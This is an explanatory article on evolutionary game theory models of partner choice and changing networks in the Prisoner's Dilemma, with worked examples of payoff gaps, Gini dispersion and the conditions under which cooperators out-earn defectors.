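# Partner choice, changing networks and payoff inequality between cooperators and defectors

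## How do these models work, and what does payoff inequality mean in them?

Partner choice, in the theory of cooperation, is any rule that lets an agent choose, refuse or drop the agents it plays with. Biologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists study it with simulated populations whose members repeatedly decide whether to give something up so that a partner gains. Cooperators do this, while defectors only take what their partners give. Early models mostly gave agents no control over whom they met. For example, in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, every strategy played every other one. Once agents can leave, cooperators can in principle gather together and shut defectors out, and cooperation usually becomes more common. Whether cooperators also end up richer than defectors depends on how a modeller sets up the game and the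 network, and on what the modeller counts as inequality.

### The game and the network

Nearly all of these models use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward), and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). If one defects on a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma, because a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues use in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. They also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

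The cost-and-benefit version has only two numbers. A cooperator loses c and its partner gains b, with b larger than c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* that, in this version, switching from cooperation to defection gains an agent c against any partner. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, switching gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

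Some papers add a constant to every payoff in the table. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, add c, which makes S equal to 0. If everyone plays the same number of games, this does not change who does better than whom. It matters when an agent can have no partner and earn 0, because a cooperator then saves c by dropping a defector if S = −c, but saves nothing if S = 0.

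An agent's partners come from a network. A tie links two agents, who play the game with each other for as long as it lasts, and an agent's degree is its number of ties. Ties never change in a fixed network, while agents in a dynamic network make and cut them during play. Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to have ties to other cooperators more often than expected by chance.

Suppose a network consists of three cooperators, all tied to each other, and one defector tied to each of them. In one round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperator earns 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, and the defector earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

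### Choosing, refusing, leaving, replacing

Ashlock and colleagues combine partner choice with refusal. Each of their thirty agents keeps an estimate of its expected payoff from every other agent. After an encounter, it updates that estimate to ω × the old estimate + (1 − ω) × the latest payoff, so a larger ω gives past payoffs more weight. In every iteration, an agent makes an offer to the agent with the highest estimate, if that estimate is at least τ, and refuses offers from agents with estimates below τ. An agent whose offer is refused gets a refusal payoff, and one that neither makes nor accepts offers gets a "wallflower" payoff. Ashlock and colleagues also report that, in earlier simulations, predatory agents used partner choice to find and keep victims, as long as they defected rarely enough to be tolerated.

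*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler mechanism, in which agents play in pairs and either partner can end the pairing after any round. Both then enter a pool, where they are randomly matched with new partners whose past they don't know. Agents can leave to escape a defector, but defectors can also leave to escape retaliation, so it isn't obvious in advance whom the option helps.

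Russell and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error. They reduce partner choice to stay-or-switch rules, which they impose on every pair. Under out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Under reverse out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both defected. Always-stay and always-switch ignore behaviour and serve as baselines.

On a network, agents usually leave a partner by rewiring, which means replacing the tie with one to someone else. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006), an agent is satisfied with a tie if the partner cooperates and dissatisfied if the partner defects. When a cooperator is tied to a defector, only the cooperator is dissatisfied, and it can redirect the tie to a random neighbour of the defector with a probability that rises with its own payoff and falls with the defector's.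 If both defect, the same comparison determines who keeps the redirected tie. Payoff inequality therefore affects who controls the network. For example, a defector earning 15 is more likely to keep its tie to a cooperator earning 6 than a poor defector would be. Other rules don't limit the new partner to the old partner's neighbours. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one that picks a random member of the population, which keeps the number of ties constant and lets cooperators gain ties from dissatisfied defectors.

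The models also differ in how agents form and drop ties. In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021), either side can drop a tie, but both must agree to a new one. In *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (Abián, Bernad and colleagues, 2026), either side can also drop a tie, but agents do so only when they have more partners than they are aiming for, and they mostly drop the partners who have defected on them most. An agent with room for more ties will therefore keep a defector for a while.

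In some models, ties end without anyone deciding to end them. *Coevolutionary games*, a review of the field by Perc and Szolnoki (2009), describes "active linking", a rule by Pacheco and colleagues under which a tie has an expected lifetime that depends on the types at its two ends. Perc and Szolnoki also argue that a fair model should treat defectors as equally skilful at finding partners, because the success of cooperation is no surprise if only cooperators can sort themselves. One model they discuss, by Fu and colleagues, doesn't meet that standard because only cooperators may switch partners.

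### Copying the better paid

In most of these models, agents change strategy by imitation. Occasionally an agent compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. A common rule sets the probability of copying at 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the agent's own and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. Santos and colleagues mostly use β = 0.005, at which a cooperator with a payoff of 6 copies a defector with a payoff of 15 with probability 0.51. At β = 1, the probability would be above 0.999. Under a stricter rule, each agent always copies the neighbour with the highest payoff.

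Under that harsher rule, all three cooperators in the four-agent network copy the defector. In the next round, every agent earns 1 from each of its three ties, or 3 in all. The original defector's earnings fall from 15 to 3 because its success led the others to copy it.

Cooperators can survive if ties change fast enough relative to strategies. Santos and colleagues define W as the time scale of strategy change divided by the time scale of tie change. Each simulation event is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and otherwise an attempt to rewire a tie. The network is fixed at W = 0. At W = 4, four in five events are rewiring attempts. Analysts often study the limit of very large W, because the network then settles before any strategy changes and its state depends only on the current mix of strategies. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) uses this limit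 for agents whose level of cooperation can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Summed or averaged, fixed or changing

Whether a model sums an agent's payoffs over its ties or averages them has a large effect on inequality, and can change whether cooperators or defectors earn more even when the network and behaviour are the same. Suppose a cooperator earns 3 from each cooperating partner and a defector earns 5. If the cooperator has ten such partners and the defector has two, the cooperator has the higher total, 30 to 10, but the defector has the higher average, 5 to 3.

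Maciejewski and colleagues show that when all agents have the same degree, the choice between summing and averaging payoffs only changes how strongly selection acts. In networks with unequal degrees, it changes the outcome. Summing favours agents with many ties, because many small payoffs can exceed a few large ones, and networks with such hubs then support more cooperation. Averaging can remove that advantage altogether. They interpret summing as everyone playing the same game at different rates, and averaging as agents in different positions effectively playing different games. Summing also widens the range of payoffs at both ends. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) makes this point for a group version of the dilemma, in which members contribute to a common pot. Agents with more neighbours take part in more games, so they can win more and lose more.

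In the simulations of *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), where a few agents have very many ties and most have few, raising the average number of ties per agent lowered cooperation when payoffs were summed and raised it when they were averaged. Cooperation on dynamic networks seems to depend less on how payoffs are calculated. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that when payoffs were divided by the number of neighbours, cooperation evolved on dynamic networks but not on static ones.

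A model that averages an agent's payoffs across its partners cannot show inequality in wealth that comes simply from having more partners. Tsvetkova averages within each round, whereas Santos and colleagues and Abián and colleagues sum payoffs. Modellers who average must also decide what an agent with no ties earns, since it has no payoffs to average.

Models also differ in whether strategies are fixed. In Tsvetkova's model, some agents always defect, some always cooperate, and the rest cooperate when enough of their partners did so in the last round. No agent changes type, and payoffs accumulate over 100 rounds, so a defector that loses its partners early can stay poor to the end. In an imitation model, the same defector would probably copy a richer neighbour and stop being a defector. Such a run can end with only cooperators, and any remaining inequality is then among them. Santos and colleagues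 also forbid cutting an agent's last tie, so every defector in their model keeps at least one partner. Ashlock and colleagues' model is in between, because an agent keeps its strategy for a whole tournament, and then offspring of the best scorers replace the worst.

### Four measures

The payoff gap is the average payoff of cooperators minus the average payoff of defectors. It is positive when cooperators earn more.

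Dispersion is how unequal payoffs are across all agents, whatever they did to earn them. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where n is the number of agents, xᵢ is the payoff of agent i, x̄ is the average payoff, and the double sum runs over every ordered pair. G is 0 when all earn the same. When one agent has everything it is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 in a large population but only 0.75 among four agents. Abián and colleagues divide by n(n − 1) in place of n², so their values run higher, and they use absolute payoffs in the denominator because some of their agents end up below zero.

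Correspondence is how closely agents' payoffs follow how often they cooperated. Tsvetkova separated it from dispersion in these games, citing a parallel distinction that Freda Lynn and colleagues had drawn for status hierarchies. The reasoning is partly moral. If agents behave differently because of whom they happened to meet, the concern is a wide spread of payoffs, but if they are responsible for their behaviour, the concern is whether defectors end up better off than cooperators. Tsvetkova measures correspondence by the Pearson correlation between the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated and its final payoff. The correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently payoff follows cooperation, regardless of how much money is at stake.

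Total payoff is the sum of all agents' payoffs, and stands for the group's resources.

If the three cooperators in the four-agent network cut the defector off, we can compare a round before the cut with a round after it.

| | Defector has three ties | Defector has none |
|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator's payoff | 6 | 6 |
| Defector's payoff | 15 | 0 |
| Payoff gap | −9 | +6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.25 |
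| Correlation of cooperating with payoff | −1 | +1 |
| Total payoff | 33 | 18 |

Before the cut, six ordered pairs consist of a cooperator and the defector, and the payoffs in each pair differ by 9. The differences sum to 54, so the Gini coefficient is 54 / (2 × 16 × 8.25) = 54 / 264 ≈ 0.20. After the cut, the payoffs in each pair differ by 6, and the coefficient is 36 / 144 = 0.25.

Cutting the three ties completely reverses the inequality in the cooperators' favour, as measured by the payoff gap and by correspondence, but makes the group slightly more unequal as measured by dispersion. The total payoff falls by almost half, because each tie yielded T + S = 5. The cooperators still earn 6 each, so they are ahead only because the defector lost its entire payoff.

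Some of these results depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Abián and colleagues charge each agent 2 per tie per round, which turns payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 3, 1, −1 and −2. With that charge, each cooperator in the same network earns 0 and the defector 9 before the cut; afterwards they earn 2 and 0. The payoff gap, the correlation and the total all move the same way as before (the total drops from 9 to 6). But the cooperators now gain from the cut, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.25, whereas it rose without the charge. The Gini coefficient doesn't change if a modeller doubles every payoff, which is why Tsvetkova uses it to compare experiments with very different stakes, but it does change with a flat charge per tie. So a claim that a rule for cutting ties makes payoffs more or less equal means little unless we know the charge per tie.

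## When does the freedom to cut ties make cooperation pay better than defection?

In the four-agent network, the cooperators cut the defector off and it never came back. In most models a defector can come back, because agents keep making new ties and often can't tell beforehand who will cooperate. The standard argument for partner choice is that cooperators still earn more, because they drop defectors soon after meeting them and keep other cooperators. Their ties to each other therefore last longer than their ties to defectors, so at any moment they have more cooperating partners than chance would give them, even if everyone picks new partners blindly. But this assortment makes cooperators earn more only if their ties to defectors are short enough, because a defector with a steady supply of short ties can still do very well.

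### The active-linking model

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), give cooperators a propensity α_C to seek ties and defectors a propensity α_D. Two agents without a tie form one at a rate equal to the product of their propensities. An existing tie breaks at a rate that depends on the two agents' types: β_CC for two cooperators, β_CD for a cooperator and a defector, and β_DD for two defectors. These rates are unrelated to the β used earlier for the intensity of selection. A tie between a cooperator and a defector therefore lasts 1/β_CD on average.

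Suppose that N_CD pairs consist of a cooperator and a defector, and that X_CD of these pairs currently have a tie. Then

dX_CD/dt = α_C α_D (N_CD − X_CD) − β_CD X_CD.

The first term counts the ties that form and the second the ties that break. X_CD stops changing when the two are equal. The share of possible ties that exist is then φ_CD = X_CD / N_CD, and the same steps give the shares for the other two kinds of pair:

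φ_CC = α_C² / (α_C² + β_CC)

φ_CD = α_C α_D / (α_C α_D + β_CD)

φ_DD = α_D² / (α_D² + β_DD)

Now suppose that ties settle before anyone changes strategy, in a large population of N agents of whom a share x cooperate. On average, a cooperator has N x φ_CC ties to cooperators and N (1 − x) φ_CD ties to defectors. Summing over ties, the average payoffs are

cooperator: N [x φ_CC R + (1 − x) φ_CD S]

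defector: N [x φ_CD T + (1 − x) φ_DD P].

These are the payoffs of a population in which everyone plays everyone, except that each entry in the payoff table is multiplied by the φ of the pair that earns it. So the freedom to make and cut ties has the same effect as changing the game. Whether the new game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the three shares.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, φ_CC = 0.9, φ_CD = 0.3 and φ_DD = 0.1, a cooperator's payoff divided by N is 2.7x, and a defector's is 1.5x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 1.4x. Cooperators therefore earn more when x is above about 0.08. If φ_CD rises to 0.6 and the other values stay the same, a defector's payoff divided by N becomes 0.1 + 2.9x, which is more than 2.7x for every x.

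| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff / N | Defector's payoff / N, φ_CD = 0.3 | Defector's payoff / N, φ_CD = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 1.350 | 0.800 | 1.550 |
| 0.95 | 2.565 | 1.430 | 2.855 |

The cooperators' column is the same in both cases because, with S = 0, an extra defector does not lower their payoff. The difference between the cases comes entirely from how many cooperators a defector can reach.

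When nearly everyone cooperates, the terms with 1 − x become negligible, and cooperators earn more than defectors if R φ_CC > T φ_CD. With these payoffs, that requires φ_CD to be less than 3/5 of φ_CC. The first case meets this condition, since φ_CD is a third of φ_CC, but the second does not, since it is two thirds. The other two payoffs, P and S, matter mainly when cooperators are rare. In the first case, cooperators earn more than defectors only when x is above 0.08. If agents copy those who earn more, cooperators spread above this tipping point and dwindle below it.

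For the cost-and-benefit game, Pacheco and colleagues write the condition as r > c/b, where r = (φ_CC − φ_CD) / φ_CC measures how much more often cooperators have ties to each other than to defectors. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which altruism towards kin can evolve if relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. In the paper's example b = 1 and c = 0.5, both propensities are 0.4, and a tie lasts 10 time units between cooperators, 1.25 between a cooperator and a defector and about 3 between defectors. That gives r = 0.73, well above c/b = 0.5, and cooperators do better than defectors once they make up a little over a third of the population. In a population of 100 that started with half cooperators, cooperation was almost certain to take over, whereas it had no chance if everyone played everyone.

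### How short is short enough?

The condition is about the share of possible ties that exist, which depends on how fast ties form as well as how long they last. If both types seek ties equally eagerly, φ_CC = 0.9 and φ_CD = 0.6 mean that ties between cooperators and defectors last only a sixth as long as ties between cooperators. Even with this difference, defectors earn more at every x. In the case where cooperators win, their ties to defectors last 1/21 as long as their ties to each other.

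Because φ can't exceed 1, cooperators gain little from their longer-lasting ties when agents replace lost ties quickly. They already have ties to nearly all other cooperators, while defectors keep regaining the partners who dropped them. When ties form very slowly, φ is roughly proportional to a tie's lifetime, and cooperators do better if ties to defectors last less than 3/5 as long as the others. In the first worked case, if both types sought ties 1.8 times as eagerly and nothing else changed, φ_CC would be 0.97 and φ_CD 0.58, and cooperators near x = 1 would lose their lead.

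*Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (2018) describes simulations in which linking habits evolve together with cooperation. Cooperation spreads quickly when agents seldom link at random. But once nearly everyone cooperates, a tie to anybody is probably worth having, and the agents who link most freely do best. Random linking then spreads and defectors return, so widespread cooperation can undo the conditions that made it pay.

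Short ties to defectors can also be a disadvantage. *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking* (Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) replaces unconditional cooperators with reciprocators, who cooperate until the partner defects and then defect until the tie ends. In this model reciprocators do better the longer their ties to defectors last, and they do better if agents are slow to form new ties. A reciprocator loses c to a defector in the first round but, with P = 0, nothing afterwards. If the tie breaks, the same defector may form a new one later and exploit the reciprocator's first move again. The benefit of longer ties depends on P = 0. If each tie reduced an agent's payoff every round, as in some of the models above, a reciprocator would keep losing payoff for as long as it stayed tied to a defector.

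### A core of cooperators with defectors at the edge

Active linking tends to produce a dense core of cooperators with defectors at the edge of the network. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) note in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* that people in experiments rarely cut ties with cooperators and regularly drop defectors. If β_CC is close to zero and β_DD is large, almost all possible ties between cooperators exist and almost none between defectors.

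These two assumptions don't guarantee that cooperators earn more than defectors, because they allow φ_CD to be anything between 0 and 1, and φ_CD determines who earns more. One of Bara and colleagues' own models shows how much this matters. At each step, the model draws two agents at random and lets one of them alone decide about their tie. The decider makes or keeps the tie if the other agent is a cooperator, and cuts it or leaves it unmade if the other is a defector. With 20 agents, 15 of them permanent cooperators, every starting network ended up with the same kind of core and edge.

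In the long run each cooperator has ties to all 14 others. A tie between a cooperator and a defector exists half the time, because the defector makes it whenever it gets to decide and the cooperator cuts it whenever it does. Bara and colleagues set b = 100 and c = 50, so a cooperator in the core earns 14 × 50 from the other cooperators and loses 50 to each of 2.5 defectors on average, for a total of 575. A defector at the edge has 7.5 cooperating partners on average and earns 750. In the condition above, r and c/b are both 0.5, so cooperators can at best match defectors' earnings as x approaches 1, and they earn less at every lower x.

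The result reverses when only the cooperator can drop a tie between a cooperator and a defector. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2017) studies a model by Fu and colleagues with this rule, in which the cooperator replaces the dropped tie with one to a random agent. The process runs until no ties between cooperators and defectors remain, and the network splits into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. φ_CD is then 0, and a cooperator earns more per tie than a defector. Perc and Szolnoki, however, object to this one-sided choice of partners.

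### How fast must ties change?

All of this assumes that ties settle before agents change strategies. If agents copy each other sooner, a defector's partners can become defectors themselves before they cut ties with it.

Santos and colleagues tested this with 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, and an average of 30 ties each. The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so the benefit of cooperation (b) was only twice its cost (c). On a fixed network, defectors won. Cooperators began to win when W, the speed of tie change relative to strategy change, reached about 4, and above that value they wiped out the defectors. Santos and colleagues cite an earlier result that, on fixed networks under weak selection, a single cooperator has a chance only if b/c exceeds the average number of ties, which here would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

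Cooperators gain by attracting ties as well as by escaping defectors. Defectors want ties to cooperators too, so the cooperators who survive the early rounds collect ties, and because the model sums payoffs, more ties bring a higher total payoff. The number of ties per agent was most unequal around the critical W, where the few surviving cooperators had become hubs.

The critical W rises with the number of ties per agent, because there are more ties to adjust. It also rises with the intensity of selection. When payoffs only loosely guide copying, a low-earning cooperator survives longer and has more time to replace its bad partners. These results are only indirect evidence about payoffs, because Santos and colleagues report how many runs ended in full cooperation, not what each type earned along the way. Still, agents tend to copy those who earn more, so cooperators starting from half the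 population could hardly win run after run unless they usually earned more than their defecting neighbours.

Bara and colleagues also found a threshold, near 10, but it means something different. In the model described above, they let an agent copy a randomly chosen partner whenever that partner earned more. From most starting networks, nearly everyone ended up defecting when there were fewer than ten tie updates per chance to copy. Above ten, some cooperation survived. But each run lasted only 950 steps, or five updates per pair of agents. At a ratio of 10, the 20 agents had 95 chances to copy between them, and at 100 they had nine or ten, so many agents never got a chance to change strategy. Bara and colleagues suspect that such thresholds are often artefacts of the finite number of rounds. Because defectors earn more in this model's settled network, longer runs would probably have raised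 the threshold.

The pattern reversed in one starting network, where the 15 cooperators were all tied to each other and the five defectors had no ties. Cooperation did well at low and high ratios and worst in between. A defector with a single tie to the group earns 100, while its partner earns 650. At low ratios, copying is frequent, so the defector soon switches to cooperation. It needs seven ties to the group before it earns more than a cooperator with one defecting partner, and at intermediate ratios defectors have time to form them. At high ratios hardly anyone changes strategy, so the original cooperators keep cooperating.

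The copying rule also matters. Bara and colleagues tried agents who ignore payoffs and follow their neighbours. When cooperators switched to defection only if more than half of their neighbours defected, cooperation held up at every ratio. That isn't surprising, since 15 of the 20 agents started as cooperators, and it is little evidence about whether cooperation pays.

These thresholds are on different scales, so a claim that ties must change "ten times faster" than strategies has no general meaning. At W = 4, Santos and colleagues' 1,000 agents make about 4,000 rewiring attempts in the time that each agent reconsiders its strategy once, on average. Their network has 15,000 ties, so this is roughly one attempt for every four ties. At Bara and colleagues' ratio of 10, the same calculation gives about one update for every possible pair. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, all agents reconsider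 their strategies at once, and the simulations departed from the fast-tie formulas only when the ratio fell below about 0.1.

### Consent, the price of ties and friends of friends

In the models so far, a defector could often attach itself to a cooperator without the cooperator's consent. Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, require consent for a new tie but not for cutting one, as Tsvetkova does. They also deduct from an agent's payoff for each tie, as Abián and colleagues do, but the deduction can rise with each extra partner. An agent cuts a tie if the deduction it would avoid exceeds what the partner yields, and agrees to a new one if it expects to gain more than the extra deduction. Payoffs are R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, with T between 1 and 2.

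Suppose that having k ties reduces a player's payoff by 0.05k² per round and that T = 1.4. A cooperator gets nothing from a defector, so it will cut that tie whenever it reviews it. It keeps up to ten cooperating partners. Two defectors each earn 0.1 from their tie, which makes up for the deduction only if neither has another partner. The deduction alone makes ties between cooperators long-lasting and other ties short-lived, as the standard case requires. Without it, a cooperator would gain nothing by cutting a defector and, apart from mistakes, would never do it.

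Consent protects cooperators because they have more to fear from strangers. Under the same charge, a fourth tie costs 0.35. If agents believe that 30% of strangers cooperate, a cooperator expects 0.3 from a stranger and refuses, while a defector expects 0.49 and would accept. (How agents form such beliefs, and what they know about each other, affects the outcome too.)

Hanaki and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 agents and 10,000 combinations of settings. On average 27% of agents cooperated, and in many runs almost nobody did. The average was 37% when ties had a high cost and 19% when they had a low cost. Low-cost ties produce agents with very many partners, and if one of these agents defects, even by mistake, the defection spreads before its partners can cut ties. In these networks cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. More frequent changes of partner raised cooperation, but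 the temptation payoff T mattered far more. A regression on the runs with high-cost ties suggests that raising T from 1 to 2 lowered the share of cooperators by about 80 percentage points. This fits the condition R φ_CC > T φ_CD, since φ_CD must be proportionally lower when T is higher.

In Hanaki and colleagues' model, cooperation was about 11 percentage points lower when agents always found new partners through existing ones than when they never did. This is surprising because sociologists have long argued that groups whose members all know each other sustain cooperation better. Hanaki and colleagues explain the drop by a trade-off between local reinforcement, in which cooperators keep to each other, and expansion, in which they win over defectors and so need contact with them.

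With the charge and payoffs above, a cooperator with three cooperating partners and one defecting partner earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. If the defector has no other ties, it earns 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35, so it copies its richer partner and becomes a cooperator, although it was earning more per tie. If the defector also has ties to the cooperator's three partners, as it might if it met them through the cooperator, it earns 5.6 − 0.8 = 4.8. This is more than anyone around it earns, so the cooperators copy the defector instead. Tightly knit groups are easier to exploit, at least when agents copy whoever has the highest total payoff.

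In *Cooperators unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2011) measured how often a single cooperator's strategy took over a population of defectors. This happened more often when agents could replace defectors with partners of their trustworthy partners than when they replaced them at random. When defectors could also avoid defectors, random replacement lowered the chance of a takeover, while linking to partners of trustworthy partners still raised it.

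The two results probably differ because the models start with different shares of cooperators. Kun and colleagues start with a lone cooperator, whose few imitators must first find one another, and meeting the partners of a cooperating partner helps them do so. Hanaki and colleagues start with half the agents cooperating, so cooperation is limited by how many of the rest convert. The models also treat dropped defectors differently. Kun and colleagues keep every agent's number of ties constant, so a dropped defector always gets a new partner. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, it can lose all its partners, and if its next one is a richer cooperator, it has no one else to copy.

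## How can defectors earn more than cooperators in a mostly cooperative network?

In the models so far, cooperators did well when they dropped defectors quickly. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2005) models a network in which cooperators can't drop anyone. Cooperation still spreads, typically to more than 90% of agents, but the remaining defectors earn more on average than the cooperators.

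### A network where only defectors cut ties

Agents start on a random network, each as a cooperator or a defector. In every round, each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with all its neighbours, making the same move against each. It then copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest total payoff, or keeps its own if no neighbour earned more. If the neighbour it copied is a defector, it also cuts its tie to that neighbour with probability p and forms a new one with a random agent anywhere in the network. The new partner always accepts, so the total number of ties never changes.

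An agent that has just copied a defector is a defector itself, so only ties between two defectors ever break. Eguíluz and colleagues based this rule on who would want each kind of tie to end. Two cooperators are both content, and two defectors would both prefer a different partner. In a mixed tie, the cooperator would like to leave and the defector would like to stay. Eguíluz and colleagues assume that these wishes cancel out and the tie survives.

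They illustrate the rules with six agents and the payoffs R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = 1.3. Agent c has three cooperating partners and earns 3. Agent f, the only defector, exploits agents a and b and earns 2.6. Agent a is also tied to c, who earns more than f, so a copies c and keeps cooperating. But agent b earns 2, and its richest partner is f, so b becomes a defector. It cuts its tie to f and happens to draw agent a as its new partner.

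The example stops there, but the rules determine what happens next. In the following round, b exploits three cooperators and earns 3.9, more than anyone else. All three copy b and defect. They were c's only partners, so c now earns nothing and defects a round later.

Large networks usually avoid ending with everyone defecting, a state in which agents keep swapping partners forever and have no cooperators to copy. With T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, everyone ended up defecting in 80% of runs with 1,000 agents but only 6% of runs with 10,000. The main simulations therefore use 10,000 agents, with an average of eight ties each and 60% cooperators at the start. R is 1, P and S are 0, and T varies between 1 and 2. Eguíluz and colleagues average their results over 100 runs and focus on outcomes in which cooperators survive.

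### More cooperation, but richer defectors

On a fixed network (p = 0), the share of cooperators fell as T rose and came close to zero at about T = 1.75. When agents could replace ties, even slowly, the share stayed above 90% for every T tested, and the average payoff of the whole population rose. But cooperators earned less than defectors on the changing network, whereas they earned more on the fixed one.

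The changing network eventually settles into a state in which nobody changes strategy or partners. This takes about ten rounds when p = 1 and about 1,000 when p = 0.01. In this state no two defectors have a tie to each other, and every cooperator i with a defecting partner d satisfies

Π_j > Π_d > Π_i,

where Π is an agent's total payoff and j is the cooperator that i copies. Both inequalities follow from the copying rule. All of d's partners cooperate, so if one of them earned more than d, then d would become a cooperator. And if i had no cooperating partner richer than d, then i would become a defector.

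This can happen in a network of five agents. Suppose a cooperator has three cooperating partners, and a defector is tied to two of them. With T = 1.3, the well-connected cooperator earns 3, each of its partners earns 1, and the defector earns 2.6. The two exploited partners copy the cooperator who earns 3, so they keep cooperating. The defector earns more than both its partners, so it keeps defecting. The four cooperators earn 1.5 on average, 1.1 less than the defector.

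The richest agent is a cooperator in this example and in every settled network with at least one cooperator. If a defector had the highest payoff, its partners would copy it. In the simulations, the most common payoff was higher among defectors than among cooperators, but a few cooperators earned more than any defector.

Eguíluz and colleagues distinguish three roles. Leaders are cooperators who earn more than all their neighbours. Conformists, who make up the large majority, are cooperators with a higher-earning neighbour who also cooperates, so copying that neighbour doesn't change their strategy. Exploiters are defectors who earn more than their partners, and nobody copies them. A leader never has an exploiter as a partner, because the exploiter would have to earn more than the leader. In one run with T = 1.75 and p = 0.1, about half the population copied a single leader, directly or through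 a chain of conformists.

This makes cooperation dependent on a few agents. When Eguíluz and colleagues forced the top leader in one settled network to defect, defection spread through much of the network before cooperation recovered. Similar collapses happened without intervention while networks were still settling. Typically, a cooperator received a new tie from a richer defector and copied its strategy, and the cooperator's neighbours then defected too.

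### Where the defectors' advantage comes from

In a network where 90% of agents cooperate, a defector tied to a richer defector copies it, which doesn't change its own behaviour, and eventually replaces the tie. Nine times out of ten, the new partner is a cooperator, so the defector earns T instead of P = 0. The cooperator can neither refuse the tie nor cut it later. Active linking showed that cooperators need their ties to defectors to be short, but here such a tie lasts until one of the two agents changes strategy.

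A defector whose partners all cooperate earns T per tie, and no cooperator can earn more than 1 per tie. With T = 1.75, a defector with five cooperating partners earns 8.75, which is more than a cooperator can earn from eight partners.

The copying rule also removes poor defectors from the defectors' average. A defector that earns less than one of its cooperating partners becomes a cooperator, and its low payoff then counts towards the cooperators' average. The agents still defecting when the network settles are those that earn well by defecting, and the cooperators include almost everyone else. This selection probably explains part of the gap, though Eguíluz and colleagues don't measure how much.

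Few defectors remain under this rule, even though it is designed to help them find victims. Eguíluz and colleagues think this is because victims copy successful defectors. A victim that becomes a defector then cuts its tie to the defector it copied, and that defector loses the payoff from the tie. The new defector draws a random partner, and if that partner is a cooperator with many cooperating partners and a high payoff, the new defector copies it and goes back to cooperating.

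This also suggests why the remaining defectors had similar numbers of ties, while a few cooperators had very many. A defector with few partners is likely to earn less than one of them and start cooperating. A defector with very many partners earns more than the local leader, so its partners copy it and then cut their ties to it.

### Why exploited cooperators don't defect

Most exploited cooperators could earn more by defecting. In the five-agent network, an exploited cooperator earns 1, all of it from the leader. If it defected, it would earn 1.3 from the leader in the next round. It keeps cooperating because it copies the leader, which earns 3. But the leader earns 3 because it has three cooperating partners, and an agent that copies its strategy doesn't gain those partners.

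So the outcome depends on agents comparing total payoffs. If they compared payoffs per tie instead, a defector with only cooperating partners would average T, and no cooperator could average more than 1. Every cooperator with such a partner would copy it, and any settled network that still had cooperators would have no defectors. Eguíluz and colleagues mention this alternative and note that agents would have to know how many partners each neighbour has.

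It also matters that agents copy only their neighbours. In a fully mixed population, where anyone may meet and copy anyone else, cooperators and defectors can't persist side by side with different payoffs. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, describe the kind of copying this argument needs. An agent picks another at random and, if the other earns more, switches to its strategy at a rate proportional to the difference. If x is the share of cooperators, Π_C and Π_D are the average payoffs of the two types, and Π̄ = xΠ_C + (1 − x)Π_D is the average payoff of everyone, then

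dx/dt = x(Π_C − Π̄) = x(1 − x)(Π_C − Π_D).

While both types exist, x stops changing only when Π_C = Π_D. If defectors earned more, cooperators would keep switching to defection until payoffs were equal or no cooperators remained.

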